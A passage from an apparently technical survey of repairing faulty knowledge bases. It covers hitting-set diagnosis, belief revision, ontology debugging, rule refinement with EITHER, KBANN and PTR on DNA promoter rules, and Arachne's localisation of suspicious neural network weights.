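Reiter notes that people usually consider a single fault more likely than several, because components tend to fail independently. That argument is less convincing for axioms. In the Tweety example, the smallest repair is to reject the true statement that Tweety is a penguin. The correct repair is {3, 4}, and a person who wrote one of those rules could easily have written the other because of the same false belief.

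To find the repairs, Reiter's algorithm builds a tree. It begins with one justification, tries removing each member, and looks for a justification that is still intact:

- Remove 1. Nothing is intact, so {1} is a repair.
- Remove 2. {1, 4} is intact.
  - Also remove 1. This contains the repair {1}, so stop.
  - Also remove 4. Nothing is intact, so {2, 4} is a repair.
- Remove 3. {1, 4} is intact.
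  - Also remove 1. Stop for the same reason.
  - Also remove 4. Nothing is intact, so {3, 4} is a repair.

The algorithm finds justifications as it builds the tree. It calls a theorem prover when it needs a new one and reuses those it already has, so this tree takes five calls. It also works level by level, so it finds the repairs with the fewest axioms first, and a user can stop the search at any repair size.

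### Why a complete list can be out of reach

Finding one justification in EL is easy, but the number of justifications can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the ontology contains two alternative axioms for each step. These 40 axioms give 2²⁰ justifications, more than a million, but only 20 minimal repairs, each of which removes both axioms for one step. There can also be far more minimal repairs than justifications. If ten justifications contain seven axioms each and no two justifications share an axiom, there are 7¹⁰ minimal repairs, or about 282 million.

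Kazakov and Skočovský point out in *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* that even checking whether a list of justifications is complete is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Determining whether a justification below a given size exists is also hard. Practical programs therefore produce justifications one at a time, so that a user can start working before the list is complete.

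Kazakov and Skočovský's program records the reasoning steps behind a conclusion as simple logical clauses, labels each clause with the axioms used so far, and processes the clauses with the fewest labels first, so it finds small justifications early. On a 2015 release of SNOMED CT, the program found every justification for all 5,415,670 conclusions in about 21 hours. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn had estimated that finding just one for each would take their program 58 days. One conclusion had 942,658 justifications, more than any expert could read, so the worst cases do occur in a terminology that doctors use.

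### Which beliefs to give up

Belief revision theory tries to say which changes a rational reasoner should make. Its standard form is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985. In AGM, a person's beliefs form a belief set K that already contains everything that follows from it. Governatori and Di Giusto, in *Modifying is Better than Deleting*, summarise its three operations. Expansion, K + a, adds a belief and its consequences. Contraction, K − a, gives up a belief. Revision, K * a, adds a belief while keeping the whole consistent. The Levi identity defines revision through the other two:

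K * a = (K − ¬a) + a

To accept that Tweety does not fly, we first give up the belief that Tweety flies and then add the new one. The first step, called contraction, is the difficult one. AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable contraction should meet, rather than prescribing one method.

Minimal change suggests keeping as much as possible, but there are usually several maximal sets of axioms that don't imply the unwanted belief. For the four axioms about Tweety, these are {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. Logic alone provides no basis for choosing among them. Keeping only the axioms they share avoids the choice, but no axiom is in all three sets, so all four would be removed. AGM's compromise is to keep what the preferred sets have in common, and the preference must come from outside logic.

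One postulate, recovery, is disputed. It requires that giving up a belief and then adding it back restores everything that was there before:

K ⊆ (K − a) + a

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave a well-known counterexample to recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son, and so also believes that she had a child. The book turns out to be a novel, so the reader gives up both beliefs. A reliable source then says that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe in the son again, although the only evidence for him was the novel. This is because "she had a son" implies "if she had a child, she had a son". That conditional was in the original belief set, and recovery requires the reader to keep it. Makinson defended recovery by arguing that the example relies on why the reader held each belief, which a belief set does not record.

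### Equivalent rule bases that change differently

Hansson proposed revising a belief base instead, which is a finite set of statements that someone holds or has written down. All other beliefs are consequences of these statements and are dropped when the remaining statements no longer imply them. If the base contains only "Cleopatra had a son", removing it also removes the conditional, and learning that she had a child does not restore the belief that she had a son. This is closer to how people maintain an ontology, since they can edit only the axioms in the file.

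As a result, the wording of the base affects the outcome. Governatori and Di Giusto give an abstract example that fits the penguin rules. One base contains "penguins are birds" and "birds fly". Another also contains "penguins fly", which already follows from those two rules, so both bases have the same consequences. If a certain animal is then found to be a bird that does not fly, both bases have to give up "birds fly". The first then leaves open whether the animal is a penguin. The second still contains "penguins fly", so the program concludes that the animal is not a penguin.

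Whether this is a fault depends on where the extra rule came from. If someone had separate evidence for it, the repair should keep it. If a program had only saved a conclusion to avoid deriving it again, the repair accidentally leaves behind a consequence of the rule it removed. Real ontologies contain saved conclusions. Kazakov and Skočovský had to remove them from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes do, before they could test their program on it.

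Researchers have since connected belief revision with ontology repair. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, Baader and Wassermann showed in 2024 how to use optimal repairs to define AGM-style contractions for description logics.

### Weakening an axiom instead of deleting it

Deleting an axiom would also lose true conclusions. To keep them, Bundy's *Towards a Theory of Diagnosis of Faulty Ontologies* (2011) suggests sorting the axiom's uses into those that prove something true and those that prove something false. A condition that separates the two groups is then learned and added to the axiom, like the exception in "birds other than penguins fly". An oracle judges whether the new axiom is true.

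Governatori and Di Giusto build the exception from the known facts instead. Suppose that either of two switches should set off an alarm, but both are on and the alarm is silent. A method based on deletion removes both rules, whereas theirs adds to each rule the condition that the other switch is off. This preserves more of the old rules, but the exceptions can be spurious. In another of their examples, a rule gains an exception for a fact unrelated to the contradiction, only because that fact was in the base at the time.

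*Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) describes a "gentle repair", which finds a hitting set as before but replaces each axiom in it with a weaker one. Axiom b, the definition of a hand amputation in SNOMED CT, is a good candidate because it makes two statements. The first is that every hand amputation is an amputation whose site is a hand structure, and the second is that every amputation whose site is a hand structure is a hand amputation. Only the second contributes to the error. If we drop it, a finger amputation no longer counts as a hand amputation, but the program can no longer recognise a hand amputation from its description.

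After one round of weakening, the axioms may still imply the unwanted conclusion. If they do, the method computes the justifications again and repeats the weakening until the conclusion no longer follows.

The program still has to choose which axiom to weaken. The algorithm in *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (2017) samples several minimal sets of contradictory axioms, picks an axiom that appears in the most sets, and replaces it with a randomly chosen weaker version. If we treat the observation that Tweety does not fly as certain, the algorithm picks "Tweety is a penguin", even though that axiom is certainly right.

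### Choosing questions for an expert

When logic alone doesn't determine which repair to make, someone who knows the subject can choose. *Interactive ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2011) reports 1,782 minimal repairs for one ontology about transport, too many for anyone to inspect. The program it describes instead gives that person questions to answer, and selects them by comparing what would follow from the ontology after each repair.

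Suppose an ontology contains four axioms: maths students are students, students are university members, university members are employees, and employees receive a salary. John is a maths student and receives no salary, so at least one axiom is wrong, and deleting any one of them removes the contradiction. The best first question is whether John is a university member. If he is, deleting either of the first two axioms would not help, because the last two would still imply that he receives a salary. If he is not an employee, the third axiom is wrong. Each answer halves the number of candidate axioms, so 1,782 candidates would take about 11 questions if every question split them evenly.

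Some repairs are more likely than others. For example, people who write ontologies often confuse "some" with "only", so an axiom with either word is more suspect. The second method that Shchekotykhin and colleagues tested assigns each repair a probability and asks the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most. It can stop when one repair is much more likely than the rest. In some tests, this method was almost 60% better than halving. When the initial probabilities were badly wrong, halving could need about one question fewer in short sessions, but in longer sessions the answers corrected the probabilities. In an ontology of more than 33,000 axioms, the method found the right repair after five questions on average.

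Those were simulations with an oracle that never made a mistake. Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019), in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, studied real users. First, 29 computer science students looked for five planted errors in a small ontology, using a debugger that listed possible repairs but asked no questions. The students had to narrow the initial list of more than 150 repairs by writing their own test cases. After about 28 minutes they had found 77% of the faulty axioms on average, but only ten students had found all five. A second study compared this debugger with one that asked questions. The questions made users faster and no less successful, but users often answered wrongly, and a wrong answer can rule out the correct repair.

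### Repairs suggested by language models

Researchers have recently used language models to propose repairs as well as to judge them. *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of databases that store facts as a network, scores each proposed repair on whether it is valid, meaning that it removes the violation, and whether it is correct, meaning that it matches the change that should have been made. Deleting "Tweety is a penguin", for example, would be valid but not correct.

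A logic program can guarantee that its repairs are valid, but a valid repair is not necessarily correct. *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems* (2025) compares a logic-based method with a neural network and a language model. The logic-based method could not solve the medium and large cases within several hours. On the small cases, only 66.67% of its sets of answers included the correct repair.

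*DTScribe* (2026) describes a system that generates models for reporting on digital twins (virtual counterparts of physical systems). A language model writes part of an ontology, and an automatic reasoner checks it. The system inserts the reasoner's error messages next to the faulty lines, and the language model tries again until the ontology passes or the attempts run out. This loop corrects only the errors that a reasoner can detect. It would not have caught the finger amputation error, because SNOMED CT's axioms did not contradict one another.

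Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology Refinement with Embeddings and LLMs*, looked for such undetected errors in CASTON, an ontology of metal casting with 270 concepts. They first used an embedding model, which represents concepts as points in space, to score how plausible each concept's placement under its current parent was. They then gave a language model the 30 least plausible placements, with ten alternatives for each. The language model suggested changes and rated its confidence, and two experts judged the suggestions independently. The table counts the suggestions both experts accepted.

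| Embedding model | Language model | High confidence | Medium confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on CASTON | Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Not tuned on CASTON | Qwen3-8B | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| Not tuned on CASTON | GPT-4o mini | 5 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

In one accepted repair, the ontology had classified chromite sand, a material for making moulds, as a type of moulding process, and the language model reclassified it as a type of foundry sand. The workflow made similar corrections for three other sands, so several of the six successes may be repairs of the same mistake. Both language models are small and much less capable than the best current models. The experts saw only the suggested changes, so we cannot tell from the results how many errors the workflow missed.

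The experts disagreed about one medium-confidence suggestion, which was to move semi-solid metal processing from high-pressure die casting to semi-solid casting. One thought it belonged under die casting in general. The other said that the ontology's whole hierarchy for these processes was inconsistent and needed revision, so changing a single axiom would not be enough.

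## One faulty set of DNA rules, repaired as logic and as a network

When no expert is available to answer questions, a program can use a collection of solved cases instead, changing the rules until they give the right answer for every case. In the early 1990s, several research groups did this with the same small rule base from molecular biology. Some revised the rules directly, while others turned them into a neural network, trained it, and extracted new rules from it.

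### Rules that rejected every promoter

DNA is a long string of four bases, written A, C, G and T. A promoter is a short stretch just before a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches and begins to read the gene. The biologist Mick Noordewier wrote rules for recognising promoters, based on published research. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, print them in full:

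- A sequence is a promoter if it has the right contact and the right conformation.
- It has the right contact if it matches one pattern in the "minus-35" region and another in the "minus-10" region. These are the two places where the polymerase binds, named for their distance from the start of the gene.
- Four rules give alternative patterns for the minus-35 region. One requires the six bases CTTGAC, starting 37 places before the gene.
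- Four rules do the same for the minus-10 region. The loosest requires T and A, then any three bases, then T.
- Four rules describe the conformation, or twist, of the DNA. The longest requires 17 particular bases.

That makes 14 rules, while Mooney and Ourston count 11 rules and 76 symbols in the version they used. The researchers also had 106 sequences of 57 bases each. Half were known promoters, and half came from a piece of viral DNA that the polymerase does not bind to. The rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they missed every promoter and had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing.

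The patterns came from lists of the most common base at each position, but none of these bases appears at its position in every promoter. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, put the probability of each of the three bases in the loosest minus-10 pattern at about 0.85. If the bases vary independently, only about 61% of promoters have all three. The rules require a complete match in the minus-10 region, another in the minus-35 region and a third for the conformation, so few promoters could satisfy them.

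### How EITHER finds and repairs a fault

The program that repaired the cup rules at the start is Mooney and Ourston's EITHER. It uses deduction to find the examples that the rules get wrong, abduction to find the conditions that prevent the right conclusion, and induction to form new conditions or rules from examples.

Suppose again that rule 4, "graspable if it has a handle", is missing. EITHER has six examples, of which 1, 2 and 3 are cups and 4, 5 and 6 are not. It first tries to prove that each one is a cup, and fails for examples 2 and 3.

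For each failure, EITHER works backward through the rules as far as it can and lists the smallest sets of conditions it would have to assume to complete a proof. Assuming a condition has the same effect as deleting it from the rule. Examples 2 and 3 each have the same two sets:

- "small in width" in rule 6
- "small in width" and "styrofoam" in rule 5

EITHER now searches for the fewest deletions that would complete at least one proof for every failing example. Finding the true minimum can take too long, so it uses a greedy method. At each step, it picks the set that fixes the most remaining examples per deleted condition. The first set fixes two examples with one deletion, while the second fixes two with two deletions, so EITHER tries deleting "small in width" from rule 6.

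It then proves all the examples again. Example 6, which is not a cup, now counts as one, so EITHER abandons the deletion and learns a new rule for "graspable" instead. Learning the rule requires examples of graspable and non-graspable things, but nobody has labelled any. EITHER takes the two lost cups as graspable. To find things that are not graspable, it assumes that everything is and checks which non-cups the rules then accept. These are examples 4, 5 and 6, so they cannot be graspable.

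EITHER passes both groups to ID3, a standard program that learns to classify examples by finding the features that best separate them. Having a handle is the only single feature that separates examples 2 and 3 from the rest, so the new rule is the missing one, "graspable if it has a handle".

An overly general rule base needs the opposite changes. If rule 5 has lost its condition about width, EITHER can prove that example 5 is a cup. It must remove at least one rule from every such false proof, which is the same hitting-set problem as in the medical terminology. It doesn't consider removing rules that have no alternative, since without them nothing could be a cup, and this leaves only rule 5. But if it deleted rule 5, it could no longer prove that example 1 is a cup. EITHER keeps the rule and looks for a condition that separates example 1 from example 5. Only their widths differ, so it restores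 "small in width".

If the examples contain no errors, EITHER guarantees that the revised rules classify all of them correctly. It cannot recover knowledge that the examples do not require. When Mooney and Ourston removed every rule for "graspable", EITHER relearned the rules about handles and about small styrofoam objects, but not the one about small ceramic objects, because no cup among the six depended on it.

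### What EITHER changed in the promoter rules

Mooney and Ourston trained EITHER on up to 80 of the 106 sequences and tested it on 26 others, averaging the results over 21 random splits. The faulty rules had classified no better than chance, and EITHER's repairs raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, to about 85%. ID3, which learned from the sequences without any rules, needed over 60 more examples than EITHER to reach 75%.

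Most of the changes were deletions. In the most striking one, EITHER, guided only by examples, removed the conformation condition entirely from the definition of a promoter. Noordewier, who wrote the rule base, agreed with this change and said that the condition had been only weakly justified.

EITHER handles only rules without variables, so it could not debug the Prolog programs in Shapiro's work, but a successor called FORTE can. When a program gives a wrong answer, FORTE marks every clause in the proof as a possible cause of the error. When an answer is missing, it marks every clause that failed along the way. It tries many changes to each marked clause and keeps the one that gives the most correct answers on all the examples. Mooney reports in *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* that FORTE corrected all 23 faulty programs collected from students in a programming course. It did so without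 asking anyone questions, but it needed between 35 and 121 examples of correct and incorrect results for each type of program, whereas Shapiro's method needs a person to judge a few intermediate steps.

### Turning the rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik repaired the same promoter rules with a program called KBANN. It builds a neural network that initially gives the same answers as the rules, then trains the network by backpropagation. Each observable fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a unit in the middle, and each final conclusion an output unit.

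Each unit subtracts a number called its bias from its weighted sum before applying its function, which gives a value between 0 and 1:

value = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − bias))

The value is near 1 if the sum is well above the bias and near 0 if it is well below. KBANN uses one basic weight, ω, which Towell and Shavlik usually set to 4:

- For a rule whose conditions must all hold (AND), each of its P positive conditions gets the weight ω and each negated condition gets −ω. The bias is (P − ½)ω.
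- For a conclusion that any one of several rules can establish (OR), each rule gets the weight ω and the bias is ω/2.

Rule 6 of the cup rules, "graspable if small in width and ceramic", has two conditions, so its bias is 6. If both hold, the sum is 8 and the unit's value is about 0.88. If only one holds, the sum is 4 and the value is about 0.12.

When several rules share a conclusion, each rule needs its own unit. Suppose the conditions of rules 5 and 6 all fed directly into "graspable" with equal weights. Being styrofoam and ceramic would then count as much as being small and ceramic, so the network would classify a wide object made of both materials as graspable.

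KBANN then adds connections that are not in the rules, with weights near zero, so that the network can learn conditions the rules' author left out. The promoter network has 228 inputs, four for each of the 57 positions, and about 3,000 connections.

Training required one change to ordinary backpropagation. A network built from rules begins with confident answers, even when they are wrong. With the usual squared error, the correction for an output unit with value a contains the factor a(1 − a). If the unit gives a real promoter 0.02, this factor is also about 0.02, so training barely changes the weights. KBANN instead minimises the cross-entropy error,

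−[d log a + (1 − d) log(1 − a)]

where d is the correct answer. The factor cancels out of its derivative, so a confident mistake produces a large correction.

Some changes are far easier to make in a network than in a rule base. The rule that requires CTTGAC has six conditions, so its weights total 24 and its bias is 22. A sequence that matches five of the six bases reaches only 20. If training lowers the bias to 18, any five matches are enough, and if it lowers the bias to 10, any three are enough. Expressing "any three of these six" as ordinary if-then rules takes 20 rules.

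### What the network gained

KBANN reached 92% accuracy when it trained on 105 sequences and classified the one left out. With the same number of training examples, it was always at least five points more accurate than EITHER. After about 15 examples, KBANN was within five points of the accuracy it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 to get that close to its own final accuracy.

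Part of this lead came from the learning method, since backpropagation also beat ID3 on promoters when neither had any rules. But KBANN also reduced backpropagation's errors by a larger proportion than EITHER reduced ID3's. In another test, Towell and Shavlik kept the structure of KBANN's network but replaced the weights from the rules with random ones. This network did worse on new sequences, so the weights from the rules had helped as well as the structure.

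KBANN's advantage depended on the problem. Towell and Shavlik also tested it on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded pieces out of a gene's message. This problem had 3,190 examples but fewer useful rules. KBANN was well ahead of an ordinary network when training examples were scarce, but about two points behind it with the largest training set. Shavlik (1994) wrote in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* that networks of this kind are good at discarding irrelevant parts of a rule base but less good at making up for missing ones. The promoter rules had too many conditions, so they suited the method.

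### Reading the rules back out

Training spreads corrections over the whole network, so it does not reveal which rule was at fault. To find out, Towell and Shavlik converted the trained network back into rules. They looked for M-of-N rules, which apply when at least M of N conditions hold. An AND rule is an M-of-N rule where M equals N, and an OR rule is one where M is 1.

For each unit, the method sorts the incoming connections into groups with similar weights and gives each connection its group's average weight. It discards groups that never affect the result, then retrains only the biases, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and simplifies the rule where possible.

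In one of their examples, a unit has three connections with a weight of about 6.1 and four with a weight of about 1.1. Suppose its bias is 11. Two strong connections give 12.2, which exceeds the bias, but one strong connection and all four weak ones give only 10.5. The weak connections therefore make no difference, and the rule is "any two of these three".

Not every unit is so tidy. If four conditions have a weight of 5.1, three others have a weight of 3.5 and the threshold is 10, the method produces three rules:

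- any two of the first four
- one of the first four and two of the other three
- all of the other three

The promoter network produced rules of both kinds. One original rule required all six bases of CTTGAC, but a new rule for the same region requires any three of five and ignores the first T. Many of the other new rules kept numerical weights. Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky", though much easier to understand than the network's 3,000 connections.

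The new rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than EITHER's. They also omitted the conformation condition, so two very different methods had rejected it. But both methods learned from the same 106 sequences, so any peculiarity in the data could have skewed both results.

The method assumes that training has not changed what each unit stands for. A unit labelled "minus-35" must still detect a pattern in that region, or the label on the extracted rule is wrong. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in their trained networks. This is plausible for a network built from named rules, but the units of a network trained from random weights start without names.

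The rules gave the same answer as the network for 99% of the promoter sequences used in training, but only about 10% of the time in the few cases where the network was wrong. They are therefore a good summary of what the network learned but a poor guide to why it made a particular mistake.

### Why promoters need enough of several conditions

Mooney and Ourston attribute KBANN's lead to the chemistry of promoters. The polymerase can form hydrogen bonds with the DNA at several places, and a promoter works if enough of these bonds form, with no single bond being essential. KBANN could express this by lowering a bias, but EITHER would have had to make many copies of a rule and delete different conditions from each.

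If this is right, a rule-based program should do as well as a network once it can write M-of-N rules. Mooney describes a test of this with NEITHER, a faster redesign of EITHER. NEITHER did relatively poorly on promoters when limited to strict if-then rules. Once it could also write M-of-N rules, its accuracy was similar to KBANN's and its rule base was simpler.

Towell and Shavlik had argued that the type of rule could not be the whole explanation, because any M-of-N rule can be rewritten as a long list of ordinary ones. They suggested that a network also benefits from being able to change a rule in very small steps, while a rule-based program must delete or add a whole condition. Shavlik concluded that searching through a network's weights works better on practical problems than searching through combinations of rules, though he allowed that the results might be specific to the problems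 tested. NEITHER's result is evidence against that broader conclusion, because the program also changed rules by whole conditions, yet it caught up with the network once it could express an M-of-N rule as a single rule.

### Passing blame through the rules as numbers

EITHER has to list every way of completing a proof, and the number of ways can grow exponentially with the size of the rule base. Koppel, Feldman and Segre (1994), in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, avoid listing them by calculating how much each part of the rule base contributes to a wrong answer. Their program, PTR, gives every rule and condition a weight, the probability that it does not need revision. An expert can set these weights, or the program can use default values.

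Their example is a rule base about when to buy shares in a soft drink company:

1. Buy if demand will increase and there is no product liability.
2. There is product liability if the product is popular and its packaging is unsafe.
3. Demand will increase if the product is popular and has an established market.
4. Demand will increase if there is a new market and the flavour is superior.

The rules give the wrong answer in four of six cases:

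| Case | Facts that are true | Correct answer | Rules' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Popular, unsafe packaging, established market | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 2 | Unsafe packaging, new market | Buy | Don't buy |
| 3 | Popular, established market, celebrity endorsement | Buy | Buy |
| 4 | Popular, established market, superior flavour | Don't buy | Buy |
| 5 | Popular, established market, environmentally sound | Don't buy | Buy |
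| 6 | New market, celebrity endorsement | Buy | Don't buy |

PTR starts with case 2. Each condition in rules 3 and 4 has a weight of 0.8, so it has a 0.2 chance of being a mistake. Both rules have a weight of 0.9. Rule 4 would apply to this case if its flavour condition were a mistake, which gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Rule 3 would apply only if both its conditions were mistakes, which gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036. The chance that at least one rule would apply is 1 − 0.82 × 0.964, or about 0.21. PTR continues in this way up to the final conclusion.

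It then compares the result with the correct answer and works back down. At each part, the new weight is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p) · v / u

where p is the old weight, u is the value PTR calculated on the way up, and v is that value corrected for the right answer. For the condition about flavour, u is the 0.2 chance that it does not block rule 4. Given that the right answer was to buy, this chance rises to about 0.85, so the condition's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.15. The weights of the two conditions in rule 3 fall only to 0.69, because removing either one alone would not have helped.

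Cases 4 and 5 then reduce the weight of rule 3 to 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.1 at which PTR revises a part. To decide on the change, PTR compares the support for the right answer in each case with and without the rule. The rule is essential in case 3, where it increases the support by a factor of 136, and harmful in cases 4 and 5. PTR therefore keeps the rule and uses ID3 to find a condition that separates case 3 from the other two. ID3 finds the celebrity endorsement. As PTR continues through the cases, the weight of the condition about flavour also falls below the threshold. That condition isn't essential in any case, so PTR deletes it, and the rules now give the right answer in all six.

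This resembles backpropagation, but PTR uses the weights only to search for errors, and the final rules contain no numbers. Processing time per case grows in proportion to the size of the rule base, so large rule bases remain practical.

On promoters, PTR was more accurate than EITHER, and its lead grew with the number of training examples. Koppel and colleagues attribute this to fixing one fault at a time. PTR always deleted the conformation condition, whereas EITHER sometimes failed to, especially with more examples. PTR also produced much shorter rules, by their count:

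| Rule base | Training examples | Rules plus conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original promoter rules | None | 97 |
| EITHER | 80 | 106 |
| KBANN, rules read back out | 90 | 112 |
| PTR | 80 | 43 |

The KBANN figure understates the difference, because KBANN's rules use numerical weights and would be much longer if written as ordinary if-then rules. Mooney and Ourston also found KBANN's rules considerably more complicated than EITHER's when both were written in that form. Unlike KBANN, EITHER and PTR try to stay close to the original rules.

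A short repair can work and still miss some faults. Koppel and colleagues planted errors in an artificial rule base and used PTR to repair it. In one version, they added three wrong rules. PTR usually deleted one and left the other two, because those two did not change the answer in any training case. Its repairs were typically smaller than the changes needed to restore the original rule base.

### High accuracy without any training

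Koppel and colleagues also tried the upward half of PTR's calculation on its own. They gave the original promoter rules default weights, calculated how close each of the 106 sequences came to satisfying them, and labelled the top half as promoters. This method classified 94.3% of the sequences correctly without training on any examples. None of the trained systems they compared, including KBANN, was as accurate after 90 training examples.

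They concluded that KBANN's success on this problem came from treating the rules as numbers, not from learning. That may be slightly too strong, because choosing the top half relied on knowing that half the sequences were promoters, and KBANN's network recognised no promoters before training. But the result does change the diagnosis: most of the information in the rules was sound, and the main fault was the requirement that every condition hold at once. A program that can only delete and add conditions cannot correct that directly.

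A rule base for soybean diseases had a similar fault, which Mooney and Ourston introduced when they converted it for EITHER. The original rules attached weights to symptoms and were 73% accurate. The conversion produced 73 strict rules, and accuracy fell to 12.3%. Choosing the disease that came closest to a complete proof raised accuracy to 51% without changing any rules. EITHER's revisions then added 26 percentage points.

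The promoter sequences may account for some of the remaining errors. Koppel and colleagues found 13 sequences that differed substantially from the rest. Training and testing on the other 93 gave 99.2% accuracy, but a program trained on those 93 classified fewer than 40% of the 13 correctly.

### Adjusting the strength of each rule

Rules such as MYCIN's already contain numbers, called certainty factors. When such a rule leads to a wrong answer, the rule may be sound but its number too high or too low. *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases* (Mahoney and Mooney, 1993) describes RAPTURE, a program that adjusts the numbers first. It treats the rule base as a network and changes the certainty factors with a modified form of backpropagation. If it still gets some training examples wrong, it adds a rule, choosing the conditions by the same measure that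 ID3 uses, and adjusts the numbers again. It repeats this until it gets every training example right.

Mooney reports that RAPTURE was significantly more accurate than EITHER on promoters, and slightly more accurate than KBANN, with a simpler rule base. It also improved the soybean rules and a version of MYCIN's rules. Unlike KBANN, RAPTURE doesn't need to translate its trained network back into rules, because the network is still a set of rules with certainty factors. Each rule's strength is easy to read, but small changes to many strengths at once are harder to check than one deleted condition.

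### Revising correct rules to diagnose a fault

The same methods can start from a correct rule base and revise it to match a malfunctioning system, so that the changes describe the fault. Mooney's group gave FORTE a correct model of part of the space shuttle's thruster system and the behaviour the system would show if a pipe leaked. FORTE removed the rule that the fuel leaving the tank equals the fuel arriving in the pipes beyond it, which meant that fuel was escaping somewhere between the tank and the thruster.

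A program called ASSERT began with correct rules for a C++ programming task and revised them until they reproduced a student's mistakes. *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) reports that, in a trial with 100 students, those who received feedback based on these revisions did significantly better on a later test than those who received only basic instruction.

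Mooney and Shavlik acknowledge that this research had less lasting influence than other work from the same period, but they think its ideas could be updated with modern methods. They also think extracting rules from a network is closely related to current efforts to explain what neural networks do.

Language models can now also revise rules, as in the 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues on Prolog programs. EITHER could add only conditions built from the features in its examples, whereas a language model can draw on general knowledge and replace a whole program. However, EITHER is guaranteed to end with rules that fit every training example, provided the examples contain no errors. Language models have no such guarantee, and even the strongest one in the Prolog experiments left some puzzles unsolved.

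## Finding and changing suspicious weights in classifiers and an aircraft controller

In most neural networks, unlike KBANN's, the units do not correspond to named rules. To repair such networks, software engineers adapted a method for debugging ordinary programs. The method needs only a set of tests, some of which pass and some of which fail.

### From suspicious statements to suspicious weights

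Spectrum-based fault localisation records which statements of a program run during each test. A statement is suspicious if it runs in most failing tests and few passing ones. Suppose a program fails 5 tests and passes 20. A statement that runs in all 5 failing tests and 2 passing ones is more suspicious than one that runs in all 25. Unlike Shapiro's method, spectrum-based localisation doesn't need anyone to judge intermediate results, but it only ranks statements by how suspicious they are. Statements that always run together get the same score, even if only one of them is wrong.

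The record of which statements ran would be useless for a neural network, which uses all its weights on every input. A measure of how much each weight matters has to replace it. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes a repair program of the same name that combines two such measures.

The first is the gradient of the error, ∂L/∂w, from backpropagation. The second, called forward impact, estimates how much the weight influences the output. For a weight that connects unit i to unit j, it is

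(oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) · ∂O/∂oⱼ

where o is a unit's activation and O is the final output. The fraction is the share of unit j's input that arrives through this weight, and the derivative is the effect of unit j on the output.

Each measure can mislead when used alone. A weight with a high impact may have nothing to do with the error. A weight with a large gradient may have little impact, so a repair would have to change it a lot, which could disturb the outputs for other inputs.

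Arachne computes both measures on failing inputs and on an equal number of passing ones, then divides each failing value by one plus the passing value. As in program debugging, this favours parts that matter more when the answer is wrong. Arachne then keeps the weights on the Pareto front, those that no other weight beats on both measures. In one set of tests, it kept between 8 and 14 weights on average.

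### An example with four weights

Suppose a network's last layer multiplies four activations by the weights 0.2, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1 and adds the results. A score above 0.5 means "dog" and anything else means "cat". The target score is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats.

| Image | Activations | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.5, 4, 1, 1 | 1.0 | Wrong |
| First dog | 4, 0, 0, 2 | 1.0 | Right |
| Second dog | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.6 | Right |

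There is one failing input, so Arachne picks one passing input at random, say the first dog. If the error is ½(score − target)², the gradient of each weight on the cat equals its activation. The first dog has no error, so its gradients are zero and the division changes nothing. A weight's forward impact is its share of the score. The shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the cat, and 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.2 for the first dog.

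| Weight | Gradient measure | Forward impact measure |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1.5 | 0.3 / 1.8 = 0.17 |
| w2 | 4 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 |
| w3 | 1 | 0.4 / 1 = 0.40 |
| w4 | 1 | 0.1 / 1.2 = 0.08 |

Weight w2 beats w1 and w4 on both measures, so the Pareto front contains only w2 and w3. Without the comparison with the dog, w1 would also have been on the front.

Arachne now searches for new values of w2 and w3, using all the passing inputs. A candidate repair gets 1 point for each correct answer and 1 / (1 + error) for each wrong one. Arachne multiplies the points for the originally failing inputs by α, which is usually 10. The unrepaired network scores 2 points for the dogs and 6.67 for the cat, a total of 8.67.

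The search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidates. To create a new one, it takes an existing candidate and adds a fraction of the difference between two others, for example

(0, 0.4) + 0.5 × [(−0.1, 0.3) − (0.1, 0.3)] = (−0.1, 0.4)

The new candidate replaces an old one if it gets at least as many points. With w2 at −0.1 and w3 still at 0.4, the cat's score falls to 0.4 and neither dog's score changes. All three answers are right, so the candidate gets the maximum of 12 points.

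Lowering w3 to −0.15 would also correct the cat, but the second dog's score would fall to 0.05. That candidate receives about 11.7 points. The search selects the harmless repair if it finds that one, but it would still select the harmful repair over no repair, because α makes one corrected failure worth several broken successes.

### What Arachne repaired and what it broke

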